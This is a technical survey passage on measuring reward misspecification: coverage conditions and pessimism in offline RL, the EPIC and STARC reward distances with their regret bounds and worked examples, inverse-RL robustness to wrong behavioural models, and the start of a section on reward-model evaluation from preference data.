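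One solution is to require data that cover every policy training might produce. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) show in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* why this requirement is hard to avoid if a system fits one reward model and then optimizes it. The final policy depends on the model's errors, so it could be any policy in the class, and the bound must use the worst ratio across the class.

Pessimism removes most of this requirement. The learner scores each policy with an unfavorable reward function that still fits the data. If these scores never exceed the true returns, only the comparison policy needs coverage. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that a pessimistic learner has regret of order

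H² · √(C/n),

up to logarithmic factors. Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of trajectories (each with one score for the whole), and C is the largest ratio of the best policy's visits to the data's at any step. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. They also prove that no method can do better in general, even with C at most 2 and no randomness in the environment. The rate carries over to comparisons between trajectories, apart from constants that depend on how people choose.

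C compares visits to single states and actions, which matters when a person judges whole trajectories. Such judgments provide no score for each step, so the obvious ratio is between the probabilities of whole trajectories, and that ratio can be enormous. If the data were collected by flipping a coin between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the policy always picks the first action, the ratio is 2 for each step but 2²⁰, or about a million, for the whole sequence. Jia and colleagues prove that the ratio for single steps is enough, with an extra factor that grows polynomially with H.

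*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025), however, calls coverage of whole trajectories essential, citing an earlier lower bound. The two positions probably concern different rewards, since the earlier work allowed any reward defined on a whole trajectory, whereas Jia and colleagues assume a sum of rewards for single steps. This reading fits a result by Ren and Xie that if a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds, learning can take on the order of 2^H trajectories even when the data cover single steps well.

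Pessimism is also hard to compute, since it means searching over all the rewards that fit the data. Kang and Oh replace the search with a game in which a policy and a reward model train against each other. On simulated robot tasks with 500 comparisons, their method succeeded 64% of the time at pressing a button behind a wall, compared with 0.3% for a standard method using an ordinary learned reward. On a sweeping task, their method succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 87% for the standard method.

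Probability ratios can overstate the problem, because a reward model may generalize correctly to replies that are missing from the data. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) adopts a definition from earlier work that uses the reward model's errors instead. For each reward model in a class, the definition divides the average error in comparing the policy's replies with a baseline's by the root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data. It then takes the largest of these ratios. A reply missing from the data does no harm if every model that fits the data also scores it correctly.

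A penalty answers the objection more directly, since it limits in advance how far the policy can move. In the three-option example, keeping χ² at or below 1 ensures that the proxy overestimates the policy's reward by at most 0.02 + √0.0396, or about 0.22, whatever policy training produces. The penalty also prevents the policy from learning good behavior that is far from the data.

Such a penalty has to apply to the replies the policy itself produces. Song and colleagues compare reinforcement learning on a learned reward with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their counterexample has three replies, one of which the base policy never gives. A DPO policy can fit the other two almost perfectly and still give the third some probability, because that reply never appears in the data. Its KL divergence from the base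 policy is then infinite. Reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own replies. The data then need to cover only policies within a certain KL divergence of the base policy, though these policies may still make some replies far more likely than the base policy does. Adding a penalty of this kind to DPO raised the win rate of a summarization model with 2.8 billion parameters from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered its KL divergence from 69 to 49.

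If people can label new data during training, that data can come from the current policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) shows that with large enough batches, each update produces a policy whose replies cover the target better, which reduces the error of the next update.

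## EPIC, a distance meant to hold in any environment

Weighting errors by occupancy ties a comparison to one environment. If a wall in a maze moves, the same reward leads to a different optimal policy, and the old weights no longer apply. Gleave and colleagues designed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to limit regret even after such a change, without requiring any policy training. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey (Yu, Wan et al., 2025), describes EPIC as the pioneering work on reward distances.

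EPIC first rewrites each reward in a standard form that shaping can't affect, then measures how well the two standard forms correlate. Neither step uses the transition probabilities.

### Removing the shaping

Nobody can tell from a reward alone which part of it is shaping, because the potential Φ is unknown. Averages make it possible to remove the shaping anyway. Choose a distribution over states and a distribution over actions. Draw two states S and S′ independently from the first and an action A from the second. The canonical form of a reward is

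C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is the average over S, A and S′. Now add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, and let m be the average potential of a random state. The table shows how much each term changes.

| Term | Change due to shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γR(s′, A, S′) | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| −R(s, A, S′) | Φ(s) − γm |
| −γR(S, A, S′) | γm − γ²m |

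The changes add up to zero. The term starting from s′ cancels the potential of the next state, and the term starting from s cancels the potential of the current one. The last term removes the leftover averages and ensures that adding a constant to every reward has no effect.

For example, take two states, x and y, a single action, γ = 0.9, and a reward of 0 everywhere. Give y a potential of 10. Staying in x still earns 0, but moving from x to y now earns 9, moving back earns −10, and staying in y earns −1. If x and y are equally likely, the average reward is 4.5 starting from x, −5.5 starting from y, and −0.5 overall. The canonical reward for moving from x to y is therefore

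9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.

The other three transitions also have a value of 0, so the canonical form recovers the original reward here. In general, it recovers a shaped version of the original, which ranks policies the same way.

These averages include every pair of states, even if the environment doesn't allow a move between them. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because a move that is impossible in training may become possible later. But Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can have arbitrary values on such moves.

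Shaping cancels whatever distributions one chooses, but the choice determines how far a single wrong entry can spread. Suppose the reward for moving from x to x′ with action u is off by λ. The three added terms then change by at most

λ · (1 + γ · P(x)) · P(u) · P(x′),

where P is the probability of drawing that state or action. With 100 equally likely states, 4 equally likely actions and γ = 0.99, this is about 0.0025λ. If x′ alone had probability one half, it would be at least 0.125λ. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad distributions.

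### Comparing the canonical rewards

The second step uses the Pearson distance,

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over the transitions in a *coverage distribution*. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones, and 1 for exact opposites. Even a correlation of 0.99 gives a distance of 0.07. The square root is there because 1 − ρ by itself would violate the triangle inequality.

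*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) summarizes EPIC as unaffected by scale, shift and shaping. Scale and shift have no effect because correlation doesn't change when one multiplies a reward by a positive number or adds a constant.

In the three-option example, shaping can only add a constant, so the rewards can be compared directly. The result depends heavily on the coverage distribution.

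| Coverage distribution | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the data (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Uniform (one third each) | −0.65 | 0.91 |

The rewards and the regret are the same in both rows. Uniform coverage gives the disastrous option c a third of the weight, while the data give it 1%. If c made up only 0.01% of the data, with a and b sharing the rest almost equally, the distance would fall to 0.04, but the normalized regret would still be 1.

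### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the regret from optimizing the proxy is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of the true reward over the coverage distribution. K is a coverage ratio like the one used to weight errors by occupancy, but it has to hold at every time step. K times any transition's probability under the coverage distribution must be at least each optimal policy's probability of making that transition at any given step.

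The proof shows where the 16 comes from:

1. Divide each canonical reward by its root-mean-square size. The average absolute difference between the two results is then at most 2D.
2. Under these rescaled rewards, the two returns of either optimal policy differ by at most 2KD/(1 − γ). Regret can include one such error for each policy, which makes 4KD/(1 − γ).
3. Return to the original units. The canonical form has four terms, none larger than ‖R‖₂ in root mean square, so this step multiplies the bound by at most 4‖R‖₂.

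The environment affects the bound only through K. If coverage is uniform over all transitions, then whatever the transition probabilities, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. A single distance can therefore bound regret in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, and this regret goes to zero as the distance does.

But the bound is far too loose to be useful in practice. For a grid with 9 cells and 5 actions, K can be as large as 9² × 5 = 405. With γ = 0.99, the distance would then have to be below about 0.0000015 to guarantee a regret below ‖R‖₂.

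The bound is loose even in the three-option example, where regret can't exceed 1. There is only one step, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) drops out. With uniform coverage, K is 3 and the bound is about 28. With the data's own shares, K is 100 and the bound is about 465. The data's own shares give the smaller distance but a much weaker guarantee, because they barely include the option that the optimized policy picks, so an EPIC distance means little without some idea of K.

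Skalse and colleagues found that people use EPIC in ways the theorem doesn't cover. The definition allows any coverage distribution, but the proof works only if the correlation uses the same independent draws of state, action and next state as the canonical form. Most of the original experiments instead took their coverage from actual transitions in an environment, where the next state depends on the current one. Skalse and colleagues also extend the bound, with an unspecified constant, to any two policies where the second has at least as high a proxy return, but they argue that regret should not be measured relative to ‖R‖₂.

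In continuous environments, K can be infinite, because an optimal policy may stay within a set of transitions that has zero probability under the coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues handle this case by assuming that rewards change gradually between similar transitions. Their bound then adds a term for how far probability would have to move to turn the coverage distribution into the policy's distribution over transitions.

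EPIC gives no lower bound on regret. If the next state is random whatever the system does, all policies could have the same expected return. Gleave and colleagues use this case to show that no distance can give a lower bound for arbitrary environments. A large EPIC distance means that regret could be high in some environment, but regret may still be zero in the environment at hand.

### Two simpler distances

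Gleave and colleagues had no established distances to test EPIC against, so they built two. One, **episode return correlation (ERC)**, is the Pearson distance between the total rewards of episodes. It formalizes researchers' existing practice of plotting returns under one reward against returns under another.

ERC works well if every episode starts in the same state and either never ends or always ends in the same state, because shaping then changes every return by the same amount. It fails when the start state is random. Suppose episodes start in x or y with equal probability, and we shape both rewards by giving x a large potential c. Every return from x falls by c. For large enough c, the start state accounts for almost all the variation in both returns, so the distance is close to 0 no matter how different the rewards are. If we use c for one reward and −c for the other, the distance approaches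 1 even for rewards that were identical before shaping.

**Nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC)** is the smallest average error, over the coverage distribution, between any scaled and shaped version of one reward and a second reward. This is divided by the same distance computed with a reward of zero in place of the first, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

NPEC isn't symmetric, so it is not a pseudometric. Gleave and colleagues show this with an example that has two states a system can never leave, no discounting, and equal weight on each state. The two reward functions are (0, 2) and (1, 1). Halving the first gives (0, 1), which has an average error of 0.5 against (1, 1). No positive multiple of (1, 1) has an average error below 1 against (0, 2). The distance is therefore 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other.

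It is also slow and often inaccurate, because finding the best potential in large environments requires a neural network. In simulations of a running robot and a hopping robot, the estimates often exceeded 1, though the true value cannot.

### Tests on hand-written rewards

In a 3×3 grid, Gleave and colleagues compared rewards whose relationships they already knew. EPIC gives a distance of 0 between "Sparse" and "Dense", which look different, because Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse. It gives a distance of 0.27 between Path and Cliff, which share an optimal policy if every move succeeds but not if moves can slip sideways. In the environment where every move succeeds, regret is zero, so 0.27 exaggerates the problem.

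In the next task, PointMass, a point starts at a random position on a line and accelerates left or right, with the goal of reaching the center. For one pair of equivalent rewards, the estimated EPIC distance was below 0.001, while ERC gave 0.56 and NPEC 0.58.

ERC had one advantage over EPIC with the hopping robot, which had rewards for running and for backflips, each either forward or backward. EPIC put every running reward at about 0.71 from every backflip reward, as if they had nothing in common, while ERC gave smaller distances to pairs that rewarded the same direction.

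### Tests on learned rewards

The most informative experiment used PointMaze, the task in which a point must move around a wall to a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards for it:

- **Regression** fits a model directly to values of the true reward.
- **Preferences** fits a model to comparisons between short pieces of behavior.
- **Adversarial, state only** trains a reward model to tell an expert's behavior from that of a policy, while the policy learns to imitate the expert. The reward depends only on the state.
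- **Adversarial, state and action** works in the same way, but the reward can also depend on the action.

A program with access to the true reward generated the labels and comparisons, and a policy trained on that reward generated the demonstrations, so the data contained no human error.

The researchers measured each reward's distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, with transitions taken from a policy acting at random, from an expert, or from a mixture that switched between the two with probability 0.05 at each step. They then trained new policies on each reward, with nine runs in the original maze and nine in a maze with the wall moved. A policy from the original maze would run into the moved wall.

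| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
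| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

(The true reward's distance from itself isn't exactly zero because these are estimates from samples.)

Among the four learned rewards, those with small distances had high returns in both mazes, although the researchers measured the distances only in the original one. The four ranked in the same order under all three coverage distributions, and each reward's distance varied by less than a factor of two. EPIC also flagged the two adversarial rewards, which had looked good because their original policies did well. The researchers repeated the comparison at several points during reward model training, and distance and regret rose and fell together.

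The other two distances depended much more on the coverage distribution. The next table shows how many times farther the state-only adversarial reward was from the true reward than the preference reward was.

| Distance | Random | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 8.3 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| ERC | 22 | 1.5 | 12 |
| NPEC | 96 | 2.0 | 50 |

This is encouraging, but four rewards in one small task are weak evidence. They fall into a good pair, with distances of at most 0.1, and a bad pair, with distances of at least 0.4, which any sensible measure should separate. Within the good pair, EPIC didn't predict which reward would produce better policies in the changed maze. The preference reward was about twice as far from the true reward as the regression reward, but its policies did better. They also beat the policies trained on the true reward, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap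 (−5.22 to −4.88 against −7.14 to −5.82). Training evidently didn't find the best policy for the true reward, a failure that no distance between rewards can account for.

EPIC did less well in later tests. Wulfe and colleagues found that it could fail to rank learned rewards usefully in two other simulated tasks. Skalse and colleagues compared many pairs of random rewards and found a correlation of 0.778 between EPIC and regret, lower than the correlations for the distances they proposed.

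### Mirage

The last row of the maze results is Mirage, the reward with a false goal behind the wall. Gleave and colleagues designed it to make their own method fail. Under expert coverage, its distance from the true reward is 0.00005, the same as the true reward's estimated distance from itself. Under random coverage, the distance is 0.017, which would rank Mirage as the best of the five candidates even though policies trained on it are among the worst.

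This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a policy trained on Mirage is rewarded for going to the false goal, which the expert almost never visits. K is therefore very large, and the bound allows almost any regret. ERC and NPEC also failed to identify Mirage as a bad reward under the same two coverage distributions.

Under the mixture, EPIC gives Mirage a distance of 0.397, about the same as for the state-only adversarial reward. The expert's actions often take the point around the wall, and the random actions then move it off the direct path to the goal. Gleave and colleagues conclude that coverage should include all plausible transitions without giving much weight to impossible ones.

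That advice is sensible, but they knew where the false goal was. In a larger environment, a designer could not know whether a mixture reaches every spot that a proxy overvalues. One possible warning sign is a wide confidence interval. Under random coverage, the 95% interval runs from 0.0035 to 0.035, because the estimate depends on the few samples that land near the false goal. For the four learned rewards, the intervals were within 1% of the estimate. Under expert coverage, the interval gives no useful warning, since all of it lies below 0.0001.

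Gleave and colleagues point out that any black-box test of a reward, including the rollout method, gives information only about the transitions it visits. But the rollout method has an advantage because training leads the policy to the transitions that the proxy rewards too highly, so the problem is immediately visible in the returns of about −30.

Bad coverage can also give a good reward a large distance. In another test, Gleave and colleagues confined a random policy to a tiny square that didn't contain the goal. The regression reward's distance rose from 0.036 to 0.705, close to the state-only adversarial reward's 0.713. The true reward probably varies so little inside the square that small errors dominate the correlation. Mirage, which matches the true reward exactly inside the square, had a distance of 0.00003.

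### Using EPIC without the true reward

All these tests compare a proxy with a known true reward, which designers rarely have outside benchmarks. When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest computing the distances among many rewards learned with different methods or data, and looking for clusters. They argue that a large cluster is more likely to be right because several methods reached similar results independently. Researchers could also study one member of a cluster closely and use the regret bound to extend some of what they learn to the others.

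The argument depends on the methods making different mistakes. If all the models learned from data that never included some part of the environment, they might all extrapolate in the same wrong way there and still form a tight cluster. Even if they extrapolated differently, EPIC would reveal the disagreement only if the coverage distribution included that part.

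## STARC, a family of distances for a known environment

EPIC can't give a lower bound on regret because it is meant to hold in any environment. But designers often know which environment a policy will act in, or have a simulator of it. A distance can then also ignore next-state redistribution, and with it every change that leaves the ordering of policies alone. Skalse and colleagues designed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics to do this. STARC is a recipe with three steps, each of which leaves some choices open:

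1. Replace each reward R with a canonical version c(R). Two rewards must get the same canonical version exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution. The map c must be linear, and c(R) must itself be a shaped and redistributed version of R.
2. Divide c(R) by its size. Any norm (a measure of length, such as L2) will do. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. Measure the distance between the two results, using any norm or any metric that agrees with a norm up to constant factors.

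EPIC follows the same steps, but its canonical form removes only shaping.

### Value-adjusted levelling

The most practical canonicalization is value-adjusted levelling (VAL). Fix any policy π, and let V(s) be the expected return from starting in state s and following π. Then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where the average runs over the next states S′ that action a may lead to. The first and last terms add up to the return from taking a once and following π afterward. Subtracting V(s) leaves the gain from taking a instead of following π right away, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of a.

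Redistribution has no effect because the formula uses only the expected reward of each action. Shaping takes one more step. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward lowers the value of every state s by Φ(s), by the same cancellation along a trajectory that makes shaping harmless. The three terms therefore change as follows:

| Term | Change due to shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, S′) | γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) |
| −V(s) | Φ(s) |
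| γV(S′) | −γΦ(S′) |

The changes add up to zero. For example, a system with two states, x and y, can stay or move at each step. It earns 1 for ending a step in y and 0 for ending it in x. With γ = 0.9 and a policy that picks each action half the time, both states have a value of 5. Adding a potential of 10 for y lowers y's value to −5 and changes three of the four rewards, but the canonical rewards stay the same.

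| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical reward of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| x to y | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| y to y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| y to x | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |

Any policy π works as long as it is the same for both rewards. Skalse and colleagues add that V may come from a different environment, chosen to make V easy to compute. This is true for shaping, but if the other environment has different transition probabilities, redistribution changes V and no longer cancels.

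### The shortest equivalent reward

Another option is to pick the shortest equivalent reward. A reward is a point in a space with one dimension per transition. The rewards that shaping and redistribution can produce from zero form a subspace, because adding two of them or multiplying one by a constant gives another. Every reward splits in exactly one way into a part inside this subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The inside part has no effect on the ordering of policies, so we can remove it by orthogonal projection, which leaves the shortest equivalent reward.

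The perpendicular part is the shortest equivalent reward. If it has length p, adding back an inside part of length q gives a length of √(p² + q²) by the Pythagorean theorem, which is never less than p. Skalse and colleagues call this shortest reward the minimal canonicalization and prove that it exists and is unique for the L2 norm, with or without weights. Skalse and Abate note that several equivalent rewards tie for shortest under the largest-entry norm.

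Canonicalization reduces the space of rewards to S(A − 1) dimensions, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. VAL, for example, assigns one number to each state and action, and in each state the numbers must average zero over the actions that π takes, which removes one dimension per state. In an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, a reward has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 entries, but only 32 × 3 = 96 dimensions affect the ordering of policies.

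### The angle between two rewards

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a standard version of STARC with the minimal canonicalization, the L2 norm, and half the straight-line distance. After the second step, both rewards have length 1 (unless one is zero), so the distance is sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between them. It is 0 for rewards that order policies identically and 1 for rewards that order them in reverse.

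In the three-option example, shaping can only add a constant, so the minimal canonicalization subtracts each reward's mean. The true reward (1, 0.5, 0) becomes (0.5, 0, −0.5), and the proxy (1, 0.5, 2) becomes (−0.167, −0.667, 0.833). The cosine of the angle between them is

−0.5 / (0.707 × 1.080) = −0.65,

so the angle is about 131 degrees and the distance is 0.91. EPIC gives the same number with uniform coverage, because the correlation of two lists is the cosine of the angle between them after centering. The standard STARC distance doesn't use the shares of the options in the data, so it can't shrink because c is rare there.

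### An upper and a lower bound

Skalse and colleagues ask for two guarantees. A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards R and R̂ and all policies with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁),

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̂).

It is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for all rewards R and R̂, at least one pair of policies with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁) has

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ L · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̂).

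Completeness also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if, under each reward, all policies have the same return. The constants may depend on the environment and the choice of distance, but not on the rewards.

Both formulas concern the largest share of the true return range that training can lose while the proxy return doesn't fall. Call this the worst-case regret. Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret, and completeness means that a large distance is never a false alarm about it. The main theorems state that every STARC metric is both sound and complete. (EPIC is neither, by these definitions.)

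The next table shows the standard distance in the three-option example for different proxy rewards for c. The true reward for c is always 0.

| Proxy reward for c | Angle | Distance | Worst-case regret | Regret of the proxy's optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 11° | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 90° | 0.71 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 1.001 | 90° | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
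| 2 | 131° | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the proxy scores b and c equally, so a training run could go from b to c and lose 0.5. In every row but the first, the worst-case regret is between 1.1 and 1.9 times the distance. But the value in the last column jumps from 0 to 1 while the distance hardly changes.

It also follows from the definitions that a sound and complete distance is zero exactly when two rewards order the policies identically. If the orderings match, worst-case regret is zero, so the distance is zero by completeness. If the distance is zero, soundness rules out any loss in either direction, so the orderings match.

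Second, any two sound and complete distances are bilipschitz equivalent, meaning that each is at most a constant multiple of the other. Let L₁ be the lower constant for d₁ and U₂ the upper constant for d₂. Then L₁ · d₁ is at most the worst-case regret, which is at most U₂ · d₂, so d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁) · d₂. Swapping the two distances gives the bound in the other direction.

### Why the angle determines worst-case regret

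The proof of soundness applies the earlier bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) to the two standardized rewards, where ε is the largest difference between them. In a space with finitely many dimensions, all norms agree up to constant factors, so this bound is at most a constant times the STARC distance. Converting back to the original units multiplies the bound by the size of c(R), which is at most a constant times the range of true returns. U is the product of these factors.

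The proof of completeness is more geometric. The occupancy measures of all policies in an environment form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. In the three-option example, it is a triangle whose corners are the policies that always pick a, b or c. A policy's return is η · R, so policies with the same true return lie on one flat slice through the polytope, and the slices for different returns are parallel. The proxy reward gives a second set of parallel slices. The two sets are parallel to each other if the rewards order policies in the same way or exactly in reverse, and otherwise they cross at an angle.

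Moving along a proxy slice keeps the proxy return constant while the true return changes. The steepest change per unit of distance is the length of the canonical true reward times sin θ. The polytope is solid in its S(A − 1) dimensions, so it contains a ball of some diameter w. Two opposite points of that ball lie on the same proxy slice and differ in true return by

(length of the canonical true reward) · w · sin θ.

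This is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The triangle has sides of length √2, so its inscribed circle has a diameter of 0.816. For the proxy that gives c a reward of 0.5, the angle is 30 degrees and the bound is 0.707 × 0.816 × 0.5 = 0.29. The actual worst case is 0.5 because the corners of the triangle stick out beyond the circle. (If the angle is more than 90 degrees, the loss is at least as large as at 90.)

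The relevant angle is between the rewards after projecting them onto the directions in which occupancy measures can differ. The minimal canonicalization performs this projection by removing the component of each reward that is equivalent to zero. That component gives all policies the same return, so it is perpendicular to every difference between two occupancy measures. Other canonicalizations, such as VAL, can distort the angle, but only by a bounded factor.

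### Is there room for improvement?

Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC metrics, and they describe their work as essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between rewards. The uniqueness result supports these claims only up to constant factors, which can be very large.

Suppose an environment sends a system to state x in nearly every run and to state y once in a million runs. In each state, a good action earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. Proxy A matches the true reward in x and swaps the two rewards in y. Proxy B does the opposite. Both are at 90 degrees to the true reward, so the standard distance is 0.71 for each. The worst-case regret is 0.000002 for proxy A and nearly 1 for proxy B. The theorems still hold because L can be tiny, but the distance doesn't help a designer choose between the two proxies.

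A better choice of norm fixes this. Skalse and colleagues prove that the range of returns, max J − min J, is a norm on canonical rewards. They suggest it for the second step, and the recipe also allows it in the third. Each reward is then scaled so that its best and worst policies differ by 1 in return, and d is the range of returns under the difference between the scaled rewards. The normalized loss from moving from π₁ to π₂ is the loss under the scaled proxy, which is zero or negative, plus the loss under the difference, which is at most d. So U is 1 in every environment.

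L is at least one half. To see this, take the two policies whose returns differ most under the difference reward. The proxy may prefer the wrong one of them, or the true loss between them may be too small. In either case, we can mix each of them with the best or worst policy for one of the two rewards. A weight of at most one half is enough to keep the proxy return from falling, and at least half of d remains as true loss. Therefore

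d/2 ≤ worst-case regret ≤ d

in every finite environment. This version gives proxy A a distance of 0.000002 and proxy B a distance of almost 2. In the three-option example, it equals the worst-case regret exactly when c has a proxy reward of 0.25 or 0.5, and it is 1.67 for the original proxy.

So the claim is too strong for an arbitrary STARC metric but nearly right for this one, which can be improved on by at most a factor of two. However, computing this distance requires finding the best and worst policies under three rewards. In a small environment with known transition probabilities, one could instead compute the worst-case regret directly, using a linear program over pairs of points in the polytope. Distances are more useful in proofs and when exact planning takes too much computation. Yu and colleagues recommend them for offline evaluation when a dataset already contains true rewards.

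The choice of norm also matters in less extreme examples. Skalse and colleagues found that, in random environments, changing only the norms changed the correlation between VAL-based distances and regret from 0.71 to 0.87.

The paper acknowledges two further limits. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and the proofs rely on this whenever they replace one norm with another. In a continuous environment, the constants that relate the norms may not exist. The definition of regret is also strict, since it covers every pair of policies and not just the optimal ones. With a proxy reward of 0.999 for c, a designer who could train to the exact optimum would lose nothing, but the distance is 0.71. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a weaker definition might allow more permissive distances.

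### Misspecified models of human behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a behavioral model, a rule that connects a person's reward function to their behavior. One common model assumes that people act optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best return still achievable after that action and β sets how reliably the person picks better actions. A third assumes that people maximize their return plus a bonus for acting randomly. All three are much simpler than real human behavior. Skalse and Abate use STARC to work out how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the model is wrong.

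Suppose an algorithm assumes model f, but the person follows model g. Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to g if every reward that explains the person's behavior under f is within distance ε of the person's true reward. They also require f to identify the reward to within ε when f is the correct model, and to be able to explain every policy g produces.

If either of the two models with randomness is correct, behavior determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, so the distance is zero in the environment where the person acted. The optimality model does worse, because rewards that order policies differently can share the same optimal policies. When ε is small, it isn't ε-robust to anything, except in the simplest environment, which has one state and two actions.

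For the two models with randomness, robustness holds exactly when the person acts as f predicts for some reward within ε of their true one. A wrong β meets this condition with ε = 0, since doubling β has the same effect as doubling the reward.

An algorithm that infers a person's reward from their behavior can get a reward far from the true one if it assumes the wrong discount factor. Suppose a person can go straight to a goal or stop somewhere on the way. Adding 990 to the reward for going to the stop and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for continuing to the goal doesn't change the behavior of a person with a discount factor of 0.99, because 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0. With a discount factor of 0.98, the same changes make the detour worth 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10 more. Since the person behaves the same way under both rewards, an algorithm that assumes 0.98 infers the same reward in both cases,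 even though the two true rewards are far apart when their distance is computed with 0.98. If that distance is close to 1, then by the triangle inequality the inferred reward is at least about 0.5 from one of them.

Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in every environment where actions affect the next state at all. The model isn't ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, no matter how close the two discount factors are. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly perpendicular rewards, but by their formula perpendicular rewards are 0.71 apart, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is still a large error.

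They prove the same for wrong transition probabilities, since redistribution is harmless only under the right ones. A tiny error can be enough. Rewards of −99 for x and 101 for y average 1 if the two states are equally likely, but −1 if x has a probability of 51%. With less extreme rewards, a larger change in the environment can have the same effect. In one of their examples, a robot on a slippery grid tries to step right and moves straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of −1 for the straight step and 2 for each diagonal one. On a grid without slipping, the first reward encourages stepping right and the second punishes it.

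Skalse and Abate later showed that a correct behavioral model doesn't solve this problem if the reward will be used in a different environment. Among the rewards that explain a person's behavior in one environment, some are at the maximum distance of 1 from each other in any environment with different transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues respond to the objection that STARC depends on the environment by saying that one can compute the distance in the environment where the policy will act. That works for checking a finished reward against a known true one, but it can't make behavior in the first environment more informative about the second.

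Another negative result is that tiny errors in the observed policy can lead to rewards at almost the maximum distance if the model of behavior is continuous, meaning that small changes in the reward cause small changes in the policy. A person who slightly prefers one option acts almost like a person who slightly prefers the opposite, yet their rewards are at distance 1. Excluding very small rewards doesn't help, because a reward that expresses a weak preference can still be large if it includes a lot of shaping.

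How worrying this is depends on the normalization. Getting a nearly indifferent person's preference backward barely lowers their raw return, but it counts as a total loss under normalized regret. The discount and 51% examples are also extreme, since their rewards are about a hundred times larger than the differences in return they produce. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case, where a single bad pair of rewards violates robustness. They suggest restricting it to a set of plausible rewards, such as simple ones. If the true reward belongs to that set with 95% probability, and the algorithm always picks from the set when it can, then ε-robustness on the set guarantees an error of at most ε with 95% probability. The hard part is choosing a set that excludes the bad pairs but still contains the true reward.

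## Ranking accuracy for language-model reward models

EPIC and STARC compare the values of two reward functions, but chatbot developers have values only for their proxy, a reward model that scores every reply. They learn about the true reward only from preference comparisons, in which a person or another AI model reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that work on reward distances assumes access to the true reward.

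Many reward models learn from such choices through the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers reply y to reply y′ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(R(y) − R(y′))).

A reward difference of 1 means a 73% preference for the higher-reward response, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Asking many judges about each pair would therefore reveal the size of the difference. But test sets often have only one verdict per pair, which gives only the direction of the difference.

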